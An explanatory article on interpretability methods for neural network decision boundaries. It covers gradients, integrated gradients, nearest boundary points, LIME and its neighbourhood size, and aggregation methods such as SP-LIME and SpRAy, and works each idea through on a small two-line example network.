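# Local and global explanations of neural network decision boundaries

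## What is a decision boundary, and what makes an explanation of it local or global?

A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier's answer changes from one class to another. A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a row of measurements, to one of a fixed list of classes. In a neural network, training on examples sets the thousands to billions of numerical parameters that determine which class each input receives. The boundary divides the space of possible inputs into decision regions, each containing all the inputs assigned to the same class.

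*Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of a decision boundary to Rosenblatt's 1958 work on linear classifiers. Later researchers used the boundary's shape to explain adversarial examples (inputs with tiny changes that flip the answer) and backdoors, which amount to hidden shifts of the boundary. A linear classifier's boundary is a straight line or flat plane that one equation describes. A deep network's boundary can bend, fold and break into separate pieces, and for an image classifier it lies in a space with as many dimensions as the image has pixels. Explanations therefore cover either a small part of the boundary or its general shape. A local explanation accounts for the network's answer to one input, while a global explanation describes the whole boundary or how successive layers build it.

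### Scores, margins and ties

A network with C classes computes a score for each of them, f₁(x) up to f_C(x), and assigns the input x to the class with the highest score. A last step, the softmax function, usually turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so a tie in score is also a tie in probability. An input x lies on the boundary between classes i and j when

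fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x) ≥ fₖ(x) for every other class k.

The inequality excludes ties between classes that score below the top class. If a network scores "cat" and "dog" equally but scores "truck" above both, the predicted class does not change at that input, so *Dynamics to decision* (2026) excludes such ties from the active boundary. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) instead defines a boundary point as one where an arbitrarily small change to the input can switch the predicted class. The two definitions agree in ordinary cases. They differ where a class's score rises to equal the top score and then falls without exceeding it, because the two classes tie there but the prediction does not switch.

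The margin is the difference between the two highest class scores, so it is zero on the decision boundary. *Neural Expansion* (2026) writes it as the score of the input's own class minus the highest score among the other classes. This is equivalent if the input's own class is the one the network predicts. If it is the correct label instead, the margin is negative whenever the network misclassifies the input.

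*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) warns that researchers use "margin" both for this gap in scores and for the distance from an input, or from its representation in a hidden layer, to the nearest boundary. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) defines that distance as the smallest displacement that produces a tie in scores. Multiplying every score by ten makes the gap ten times larger but leaves the distance unchanged, because the boundary does not move. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) states that the exact distance is intractable to compute for a deep network and instead uses a first-order estimate, roughly the gap divided by how fast it changes as the input moves.

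### What the layers do to the boundary

A network computes its scores in layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's outputs, computes weighted sums of them, and typically applies a nonlinear function to each sum, such as max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. The numbers that an input produces at a layer are called its activations at that layer, and the vector of these activations is called the layer representation.

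Liang and colleagues split a classifier into a part that turns the input x into its last-layer representation h, a linear head that computes each score as fᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ, and the softmax. Setting two scores equal gives

(wᵢ − wⱼ)·h + (bᵢ − bⱼ) = 0,

which is the equation of a flat hyperplane. However contorted the boundary is among the inputs, in the last layer it consists of flat pieces. All the bending takes place in the layers before.

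### Local and global explanations

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, give the two terms exact definitions. An explanation, in their framework, is a second and simpler model T that imitates the network f on some region A of the input space. An error measure L(T, f, A) records how badly T imitates f on that region, and a complexity measure Ω(T) counts, for instance, the rules in T or its nonzero weights. T explains f on A if its error comes within a tolerance ε of the lowest error that any candidate model achieves there, and if its complexity does not exceed a threshold κ. The scope of the explanation then depends only on the choice of region:

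- For a local explanation at an input x*, the region is a ball, meaning all inputs within a distance r of x*.
- For a global explanation, the region is the whole task-relevant part of the input space, for example every input on which people intend to use the network.

The radius r is a free choice, so a local explanation that doesn't state it can't be checked. The formula also compares T only with other candidates, so if every candidate imitates the network badly, the least bad one still passes. In their text, Fossemò and colleagues require low error, and that stricter reading is the useful one. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) makes the same distinction between local and global without using a ball. It describes a global explanation as one that characterises the model's behaviour over a wider region, independently of any particular input.

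Local explanation is easier than global explanation. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that the average error of the best local explanations never exceeds the error of the best global one. The global explanation can also be used in any neighbourhood, so the best local explanation there must be at least as accurate. A local explanation has this advantage only within its own neighbourhood.

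A group-level explanation covers a set of inputs, rather than one input or all of them, and describes what they have in common in how the model treats them. Usage varies, and *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) classes explanations of a specific group of predictions as "local". One reason for distinguishing group-level explanations from those of single inputs comes from *Evaluating Explanations*, where Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) measure how well an explanation accounts for observations taken one at a time, and separately how much it gains by accounting for them together, which they call co-explanation. An explanation that treats every observation independently has zero co-explanation, however accurate it is on each.

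### A network whose boundary is two lines

A network small enough to work through by hand shows how far local and global explanations of one boundary can differ. Its input is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂. Write s for their sum. The network computes

h₁ = max(0, s)

h₂ = max(0, s − 1)

score = h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5

and assigns the input to class 1 when the score is positive and to class 0 otherwise. One score is enough for two classes, because the score of class 0 can stay fixed at zero. The margin is then the size of the score, ignoring its sign.

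The input plane has three linear regions, in each of which the network computes a single linear function plus a constant. Where s is below 0, both hidden units output zero and the score is −0.5. Where s is between 0 and 1, only h₁ is active and the score is s − 0.5, which reaches zero at s = 0.5. Where s is above 1, the score is s − 2(s − 1) − 0.5 = 1.5 − s, which reaches zero at s = 1.5. The boundary is therefore two parallel lines, x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, with class 1 between them.

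| Input (x₁, x₂) | s | (h₁, h₂) | Score | Class | Gradient of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.3, −0.2) | −0.5 | (0, 0) | −0.5 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | (0.4, 0) | −0.1 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) | 0.3 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 1.2 | (1.2, 0.2) | 0.3 | 1 | (−1, −1) |
| (0.9, 0.8) | 1.7 | (1.7, 0.7) | −0.2 | 0 | (−1, −1) |

A common form of local explanation is the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each input number increases. The inputs (0.2, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.8) both belong to class 0, but their gradients have opposite signs. At (0.2, 0.2) the gradient is (1, 1), so raising either number moves the input towards class 1. At (0.9, 0.8) it is (−1, −1), so raising either number moves the input further from class 1.

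Both explanations are correct near their own points. Around (0.2, 0.2), the linear model x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 reproduces the score exactly out to a radius of about 0.28, and around (0.9, 0.8), the model 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ does so out to about 0.49. But the model from (0.2, 0.2) fails at (0.9, 0.8), where it gives a score of 1.2, well inside the wrong class. Enlarging the ball around (0.2, 0.2) does not solve this, because beyond a radius of about 0.78 the ball reaches past both lines, and no linear model can classify everything inside it correctly.

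The global rule is that the class is 1 exactly when 0.5 < x₁ + x₂ < 1.5. It holds for every input and explains why the two gradients disagree, because the inputs lie on opposite sides of the band. Neither gradient alone indicates that there is a band.

The boundary is simpler in the hidden layer, where the linear head makes it the single straight line h₁ − 2h₂ = 0.5. The inputs map only to a bent path in the hidden plane. As s increases, the representation stays at the origin until s = 0, moves along the horizontal axis to (1, 0), and then turns upwards at 45 degrees. The path crosses the boundary at (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 0.5), and these two points correspond to the two boundary lines in input space.

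### Behaviour and computation

The band rule describes which inputs get which class, while the account of the bent path describes how the network arrives at the class. This distinction is separate from whether an explanation covers one input or many, though writers often merge the two. For example, *Beyond Model Interpretability* puts explanations on one scale, from single instances through general principles to computational mechanisms, as if looking inside the network were a step beyond looking at many inputs.

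Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, separate an explanation's scope, local or global, from the part of the system it explains: the path from input to output, the path from input to internal representation, or the working of one internal component on another. But their summary table lists all of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computation, as global. More recent work does not fit that classification. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes two lines of research on circuits, the subgraphs of a network's computation that produce some behaviour. Some researchers look for the components that suffice for a whole capability, such as comparing numbers, and test them on a dataset of queries. Others trace how the network produces its answer to one particular query.

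All four combinations occur in the two-line network. The gradient at (0.9, 0.8) describes the network's behaviour at one input, and the band rule describes it for all inputs. A local explanation of the computation at (0.9, 0.8) is that h₁ alone would have given a score of 1.2 and h₂ subtracts 1.4. A global explanation of the computation is that h₁ tracks the sum, while h₂ becomes active when the sum exceeds 1 and then lowers the score twice as fast as h₁ raises it.

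Networks that behave identically can compute their outputs differently. For example, a different network with hidden units a = max(0, s − 1) and b = max(0, 1 − s), and the score 0.5 − a − b, assigns class 1 to exactly the same band. But its boundary crossings lie at (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0) in its hidden layer, and its units measure how far s is above or below 1. The band rule is perfectly faithful to both networks in the sense that it reproduces their outputs. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) calls this behavioural faithfulness, and reserves the term explanatory faithfulness for an explanation whose internal steps match the model's own. The difference matters with larger models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that two models can behave identically while one relies on robust features and the other on a brittle shortcut.

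### Finding groups with k-means

The two-line network comes close to classifying some inputs the other way, say those with a margin below 0.1. These inputs have sums between 0.4 and 0.6 or between 1.4 and 1.6, and they form two short segments in the hidden layer, around (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 0.5). The two groups are easy to see in two dimensions, but researchers need an algorithm to find such groups in a layer with thousands of dimensions, and k-means clustering is a common choice.

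The user picks a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the points. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its assigned points, and repeats the two steps until the assignments stop changing. Each round lowers the total squared distance between points and their centres or leaves it unchanged, so the procedure ends. The final arrangement depends on where the centres began and may be poor. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) describe an input by the sequence of clusters it falls into from layer to layer. They run the algorithm from ten random starts with a seeding method called k-means++, and try several values of k for each layer.

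The choice of k matters even in the small example. Suppose the near-ties are spread evenly over the two segments. With k = 2, the centres settle at (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 0.5), and each cluster groups inputs that are near-ties for the same reason. The first contains inputs whose sum is near the lower edge of the band, and the second contains those whose sum is near the upper edge. With k = 1, the centre lands at (1, 0.25), a point that no input to the network can produce. With k = 3, the algorithm cuts one of the segments at its midpoint, where the segment crosses the boundary, so it splits the near-ties at that edge of the band into two clusters, one for each class.

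### Model ambiguity and label ambiguity

A near-tie is a case of model ambiguity, in which the model scores two classes almost equally and the margin is small. Label ambiguity is disagreement among people about the correct class, and it does not depend on any model. Either kind is a shared ambiguity when it recurs across inputs with a common feature or representation, as in the two clusters of near-ties.

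A model's margins are easier to obtain than human votes, but its uncertainty only partly matches human disagreement. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) used two image collections with several human labels per picture. CIFAR-10H has 10,000 test images of animals and vehicles, and FER+ has 3,572 test images of facial expressions. They trained eight image classifiers on each task and compared the models' uncertainty with the entropy of the human votes, which is zero when everybody agrees and rises as the votes spread out. The rank correlations for single models ranged from about 0.24 to 0.55. On 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images and 33.5% of the FER+ images, people disagreed while all eight models gave the same answer. On only 2.6% and 5.2%, respectively, people were unanimous while the models gave different answers.

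The 50.4% needs careful interpretation because each CIFAR-10H image had 51 raters, so a single stray vote counts as disagreement. The average vote entropy on those images was low, at 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight models can also agree without each having a large margin. But the mismatch persists when the models are confident. On FER+ images where their average top probability exceeded 0.95, human vote entropy still averaged 0.156, compared with 0.247 for the whole test set.

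Text classifiers show a similar pattern. In *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025) studied tweets that five people had each judged offensive or not, with label ambiguity ranging from unanimous votes to splits of four to one and three to two. They trained a language model, RoBERTa-Large, on the majority votes, then grouped the tweets by their representations in its last layer. In over 98% of the groups, at least 90% of the tweets received the same prediction. For the most contested tweets, the groups still matched the model's predictions but matched the majority human label less well.

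## What does an explanation of one prediction reveal about the boundary?

A small margin shows that two classes have nearly equal scores at an input, but not where the boundary lies or which feature changes would move the input across it. Local methods estimate the boundary's location and these changes by testing how the network's scores change around the input. Most produce an attribution, which gives each input feature (a pixel, a word or a measurement) a number for its contribution to the prediction. How much an attribution reveals about the boundary depends on where the method tests the network and how much the boundary bends there.

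### The gradient as the boundary's normal

A two-class linear classifier computes the score w·x + b, where w holds one weight per feature. Its boundary is the plane w·x + b = 0, and the gradient of the score is w at every input. The vector w is also normal (perpendicular) to the boundary, because subtracting the equations for any two boundary points x and x′ gives w·(x − x′) = 0. The shortest path from any input to the boundary is therefore parallel to w, and its length is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

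In a linear model, one attribution can reveal the orientation of the entire boundary. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, note that the plain gradient, the average gradient over noisy copies of the input, and the average gradient along a path all give a vector of the form k₁n + k₂, where n is the boundary's normal, k₁ is a scale and k₂ is an offset. The result does not depend on which input the user explains.

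A network built from max(0, z) units is linear only within separate regions of its input space. Inside a region P, its score is w_P·x + b_P, so the gradient is w_P. The plane w_P·x + b_P = 0 belongs to the real boundary only where it passes through P. If it misses P, the gradient is perpendicular to a plane that lies entirely where the local formula doesn't apply. Even if the plane passes through P, a piece of the boundary in a neighbouring region may be closer to x.

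A small example shows how large the discrepancy can be. Take the score

x₁ + 3·max(0, x₂) − 2

and the input (0, −0.1). Because x₂ is negative, the gradient there is (1, 0), which gives x₂ no weight at all. Following the gradient, the input reaches the boundary after a distance of 2. But where x₂ is positive the boundary is the line x₁ + 3x₂ = 2, and its nearest point, (0.23, 0.59), is only 0.73 away. The normal at that point is (1, 3), about 72 degrees away from the gradient at the input. Most of the shortest route to the other class consists of raising x₂, the feature that the gradient ignores.

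In a network with more than two classes, the normal to the boundary between classes i and j is the gradient of the difference between their scores, fᵢ − fⱼ. The gradient of fᵢ alone also gives weight to features that raise both scores equally, although changing those features doesn't move the input closer to the boundary.

### Exact computation in a region and along a line

For a piecewise-linear network, a user can compute both the linear formula that applies in a region and the region's limits. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) does this with a method called OpenBox, which runs the input through the network and records which hidden units are on. Units that are on pass their values through unchanged and the rest output zero, so every layer is linear as long as the on–off pattern stays fixed. Combining the layers gives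 a single weight matrix and a constant. The conditions that keep each unit on or off are linear inequalities in the input, and together they define the region, a convex polytope.

At (0.9, 0.8) in the two-line network, the explanation consists of the score 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ and the conditions s > 0 and s > 1, where s = x₁ + x₂. These conditions keep the two hidden units on. OpenBox drops the first because the second implies it. The score's weights are just the gradient, but the constant and the inequalities let the user check whether the plane where the score is zero passes through the region. Here it does, at s = 1.5.

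Chu and colleagues tested the method on pairs of clothing categories from the Fashion-MNIST image collection, using networks with only ten hidden units. Ten units have 1,024 possible on–off patterns, but the training images produced 78 of them for ankle boots against bags and 23 for coats against pullovers. On 600 test images per pair, the closed-form result matched the network's output exactly. In about half the cases, an image and its nearest neighbour had the same closed-form result because they shared a region.

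Larger networks have much smaller linear regions relative to the data. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) examined three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. A straight line from an all-black image to a test image crossed on average about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 linear regions in the three networks. An exact formula for one of those regions describes the network on only a tiny part of the line.

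Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, ExactLine, computes all the linear pieces of a network along a line through its input space. Along the line, the value entering each first-layer unit changes at a constant rate, so a simple division gives the point where it crosses zero. The algorithm cuts the line at these points and repeats the procedure within each segment for the next layer. After the last layer, the network is linear on every segment, and the user can find every boundary crossing on the line by solving one linear equation per segment and pair of classes. Sotoudeh and Thakur applied this to a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. On one line of head-on approaches, they found a stretch that a plot from sampled points had missed, where the network advised a strong left turn in the middle of a range where it otherwise advised a weak one.

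They also followed lines from images to slightly altered copies that the network classified differently. The gradients on the segments of these lines differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Even over these short distances, the starting gradient poorly predicted the slope near the boundary.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example of what a single gradient can miss. The function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, although the feature accounts for the whole rise. Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

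IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, so in the one-feature example the whole change of 1 is attributed to x.

Averaging gradients along a path can also hide boundary crossings. In the two-line network, the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1) both belong to class 0 with a score of −0.5. The line between them enters the class-1 band at s = 0.5 and leaves it at s = 1.5. The gradient is (1, 1) on the first half of the line and (−1, −1) on the second, so the two halves cancel and both features receive zero attribution. For the input (0.9, 0.8), the attributions are small and positive, 0.16 and 0.14, even though raising either feature there lowers the score. Integrated gradients divides the difference in score between two points among the features, and the resulting attributions need not match the direction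 of any boundary between those points.

The attribution also depends on the baseline. A pixel that equals its baseline value gets zero attribution because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero. In examples from Wang and colleagues, the background received more attribution than the dog when the baseline was the dog's colour.

Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line by arguing that, among single-path methods, only this one always gives equal attributions to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line with a different path, and points out that other paths retain completeness and may lose only this symmetry. The original uniqueness claims also had counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023)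 sets out different sets of conditions that single out the straight-line method, but none of these conditions involves a decision boundary.

Most users approximate the integral by sampling gradients at evenly spaced points. The usual advice is to add points until the attributions roughly sum to the change in score. Because the gradient is constant on each of ExactLine's segments, Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute the integral exactly and check this advice. Following it on their three CIFAR-10 networks gave attributions with average relative errors of 25%, 24% and 45%. The attributions can sum to nearly the right total even when those for individual pixels are wrong. To get within 5% of the exact values, the standard sum needed on average 137, 150 and 269 points, leaving out images that needed more than 1,000. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each interval,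 needed 92, 92 and 223.

### Searching for the nearest boundary point

A more direct approach is to search for the smallest change to the input that changes the predicted class. A counterfactual explanation is a modified input that the model assigns to a different class. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) point out that a continuous model has no closest counterfactual, because there is always another point slightly nearer to the boundary. They instead look for the closest "flip point", which is a point on the boundary itself. The displacement to that point shows how much each feature must change. Where the boundary is smooth, the displacement is also perpendicular to it.

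Wang and colleagues note that finding the exact nearest boundary is NP-hard for piecewise-linear networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary ran several solvers, starting each from the input itself. The solvers almost always reached the same boundary point, which makes it likely, though not certain, that this point was the closest.

The test network had 12 layers and classified CIFAR-10 images as ships or planes with 84% accuracy. It used smooth units and took 200 numbers summarising each image as input, so the results are evidence about curved boundaries rather than linear regions. Studies of margins use a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, the score gap divided by its rate of change. For images closer than 0.01 to the boundary, this estimate was smaller than the true distance by a factor of about 2. For more distant images it was too small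 by a larger factor, sometimes 20 or more.

The gradient worked better as a search direction. Moving along it until the class changed gave a distance that averaged 1.06 times the shortest one, although for 7% of the images the path left the range of valid pixel values first. Yet the gradient often pointed well away from the closest flip point, and the angle between them tended to grow with the distance to the boundary. These results suggest that the boundary is almost equally close in quite different directions. The closest flip point would then be one of several small changes that alter the prediction, so readers should not treat its list of features as the only one.

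### Boundary-based attribution and robust training

Wang and colleagues use the nearest boundary point to correct gradient-based attributions. Their boundary-based saliency map takes the gradient at that point instead of at the input. Their boundary-based integrated gradients uses the point as the baseline, so the path runs only from the boundary to the input. For the earlier score x₁ + 3·max(0, x₂) − 2, the first method gives (1, 3), the correct normal. The second divides the input's score of −2 into −0.23 for x₁ and −1.77 for x₂.

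The ordinary gradient at an input approximates the normal at the nearest boundary point if the gradient changes slowly enough between them. Suppose it changes by at most λ per unit of distance within a ball that reaches the boundary point. Then the gradients at the input and at that point differ by at most λ times the distance between them. Robust training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause errors, tends to make the gradient change more slowly, so it should bring attributions closer to boundary normals.

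Wang and colleagues compared publicly available ResNet50 networks on 1,500 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. They approximated the boundary point nearest each photograph by running three attack algorithms and keeping the closest result.

| Training | Gradient against boundary gradient | Integrated gradients against boundary-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.48 | 17.07 |
| Robust, Euclidean changes up to 3.0 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
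| Robust, each pixel changed by up to 4/255 | 2.25 | 1.74 |
| Robust, each pixel changed by up to 8/255 | 1.61 | 1.45 |

The numbers are average Euclidean distances between the two attribution vectors. With robust training, the first of these distances fell from 59.9 to 1.23 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. This is weaker evidence of better alignment than the size of the drop suggests. Two vectors of length one can differ by at most 2, so these vectors were not scaled to length one, and robust training would reduce the distances simply by making gradients smaller. Comparing angles would separate better alignment from smaller gradients. The boundary gradient is also taken from a single class's score, so it is not exactly normal to the boundary when there are many classes.

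A second test compared each attribution with a box that people had drawn around the object. For the standard network, 54% of the attribution from boundary-based integrated gradients lay inside the box, compared with 50% for ordinary integrated gradients. Of the attributions inside the box, 87% were positive for the boundary-based method and 51% for the ordinary one. The boundary-based saliency map did no better than the plain gradient, as both scored 47% on the first measure and 50% on the second. Wang and colleagues conclude that one piece of boundary is too little and that an explanation should combine several nearby pieces. However, because the boxes mark only the object, even a perfectly accurate attribution would score badly on this test if the network relied on the background.

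### LIME and the size of the neighbourhood

The methods so far mostly need access to the network's gradients. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs only its outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image.
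2. Run the classifier on each copy and record the probability of the class in question.
3. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the input and σ, the kernel width, sets the size of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a linear model to the recorded probabilities by weighted least squares, allowing only a limited number of features.

The fitted weights are the explanation. In one example, a classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy turned out to rely on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers.

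*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that LIME's weights are proportional to the gradient when the classifier is linear. In that case, the weights recover the boundary's normal. The paper also shows that poorly chosen settings can make LIME miss important features, and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) finds that a weight can cancel to zero at certain kernel widths.

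The two-line network shows that a linear fit can give zero weight to features that affect the class. Suppose the neighbourhood is the unit square, where both numbers lie between 0 and 1, and all its points count equally. Replacing (x₁, x₂) with (1 − x₁, 1 − x₂) turns the sum s into 2 − s, which leaves the score unchanged. The same replacement reverses the sign of both weights in a linear model. The best-fitting weights must therefore equal their own negatives, so both are zero. Yet at (0.2, 0.2), raising either feature to 0.4 changes the class. The fitted model is the constant 1/6, which puts the whole square in class 1. It gives the right class on three quarters of the square but explains none of the variation in the score.

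Around other inputs the weights depend on the size of the neighbourhood. This table gives the best-fitting weight, which is the same for both features, over squares centred on (0.4, 0.4):

| Half the side of the square | Weight on each feature |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.47 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | −0.12 |

The smallest square gives the gradient. Larger squares include more of the region where the score falls, until the sign reverses and the explanation points away from class 1.

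Making the neighbourhood as small as possible does not always help. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) trained on measurements of wines. At a kernel width of 0.1, every fitted weight was zero, because LIME had drawn its copies without regard to the width and the kernel then gave nearly all the weight to the input itself. Increasing the width from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features. They propose drawing the copies from a distribution that shrinks with the width. As the width shrinks, the fitted weights then approach the gradient for a smooth classifier. They approach zero for a random forest, whose output is constant between steps, and in the flat part of the two-line network where s is negative.

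To reveal the boundary, a neighbourhood must be large enough to reach it and small enough for one plane to fit the part inside. Around (0.2, 0.2), any radius between about 0.07 and 0.78 works. Around (0.5, 0.5), no radius works, because both lines are 0.35 away and any ball that reaches one also reaches the other.

Moving the centre of the sample to the boundary solves this problem. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) first search for the nearest point across the boundary, then sample in a ball around it and fit a linear model. They measured how well each fitted model reproduced the classifier's answers close to the input, on one artificial and four real datasets. LIME's average scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.89. Narrowing its kernel raised these averages by at most 0.07 and lowered one. Sampling around the boundary gave averages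 of 0.79 to 0.98. However, for an input such as (0.5, 0.5), this method would describe only one of the two lines. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) therefore warns that a neighbourhood may need several boundary points in different directions.

Another option is a more flexible local model, which can follow a bend in the boundary. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear fit with a tree-based one. A flexible model is harder to read than a list of weights, though, and the user still has to choose the neighbourhood.

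Explanations that use a large neighbourhood can also credit features that have no effect near the input. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) considers a model that uses features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is negative, and features 3 and 4 when it is positive. For an input with a negative feature 6, features 3 and 4 have no local effect. Local Shapley values still generally give them credit, because they average a feature's effect over all combinations of known and unknown features, and some of those combinations leave feature 6 unknown. LIME has a similar problem with this model.

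### Neighbourhoods in a learned space

Shifting an object in an image by a few pixels changes many pixel values without changing what people see, so pixel distance is a poor measure of how alike two images are. In *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020) instead measure distance in the latent space of a variational autoencoder, a network they train to compress each image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the image from it.

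The method encodes the input and selects the nearest training images from the opposite class. It finds a boundary crossing on the line to each of these by repeated halving, and keeps the closest crossing. It then generates points around that crossing, decodes them into images, has the classifier label them, and fits a linear model to the labels. Instead of pixels, the linear model uses attributes such as "smiling" or "blurry", which the user has defined with labelled examples.

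One test of the method used generated images of artificial flowers, whose classes were defined by two planes over petal length, colour and similar properties, so the correct answer was known. A network learned the task with 98.75% accuracy on test images, so its boundary should lie close to those planes. Over 50 test images, the explanations had an average cosine similarity of 0.925 with the better-matching plane, where 1 means the same direction. A version of LIME that used the same attributes reached 0.719, and a single linear model of the whole dataset reached 0.454. When compared with the nearest plane instead, the three methods scored lower, at 0.858, 0.570 and 0.403 respectively.

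The advantage was smaller on photographs of celebrities, where the classifier separated smiling women from everyone else. Averaged over 30 images, the new method's direction reached the boundary at a latent distance of 2.0, compared with 2.1 for the LIME version. Both methods showed that the classifier depended on open mouths and blur, and a pixel heat map cannot represent blur.

These results cover only images that kept their class after the autoencoder compressed and rebuilt them, about 90% of the flowers and 91% of the faces. The rest were already on the wrong side of the boundary once decoded. The attributes can also be misleading. If every man in the labelled examples has short hair and every woman long hair, the attribute "male" will partly measure hair length, and the explanation of the boundary will mix up sex and hair length.

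## Can many local explanations be combined into a global one?

Researchers mainly combine local explanations by selecting a few explained examples for a person to read, clustering attribution heatmaps, or merging local rules. The first two methods keep feature weights but discard the constants that fix the boundary's position, so they can show which features matter across many inputs but not where the class changes. Merged rules keep some of the boundary's positions but represent its shape crudely.

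### Choosing representative examples

Ribeiro and colleagues extended LIME to whole models with a method called SP-LIME, for "submodular pick". The user sets a budget, which is the number of explanations they are willing to read. SP-LIME explains every input in a dataset and records the absolute sizes of the weights in a matrix W, with one row per input and one column per feature. For text, the importance of feature j is

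Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ),

so a word that explains many documents scores highly. The coverage of a set of inputs is the total importance of every feature that has a nonzero weight in at least one of their explanations. SP-LIME starts with no inputs and repeatedly adds the one that raises coverage most. Finding the best set is NP-hard, but this greedy procedure always reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible coverage, or about 63%.

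Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME by asking people to choose the better of two classifiers. The first was the atheism-or-Christianity classifier that relied on message headers. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on newly collected web pages. The second, trained after many misleading words were removed, scored 88.6% and 69.0%, so held-out accuracy alone favours the worse classifier. Participants saw six-word explanations of six documents. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for text, reports that 75% chose the better classifier when the documents were selected at random. More did so when SP-LIME selected them.

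Coverage depends on which features appear, regardless of the direction of their effect. In the two-line network, LIME's small-neighbourhood weights at (0.2, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.8) differ only in sign, so once SP-LIME has picked either input, the other adds no coverage. A user with a budget of two might see two inputs from the same side of the band and not learn that the other side exists.

The method is also slow, because it needs a LIME explanation of every input before it can choose any. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, Google's image classifier, so a thousand images would take about a week at that speed. They also left the selection step for images unsolved, because a patch of one image has no obvious counterpart in another.

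### Clustering heatmaps

Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, groups attributions instead of selecting them. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe the steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the output score backwards through the model, and each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions.
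2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size.
3. Link similar heatmaps in a graph and compute the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from it. These give each heatmap a short list of coordinates, which an algorithm such as k-means can cluster.
4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, which indicates well-separated clusters, and inspect those clusters by eye.

SpRAy was applied to classifiers of PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One of these was a Fisher vector model, an older kind of image classifier that is not a neural network. Its heatmaps for "horse" formed four clusters. One centred on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two centred on a source tag, a line of text naming the picture's origin, with one cluster for portrait images and one for landscape images. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

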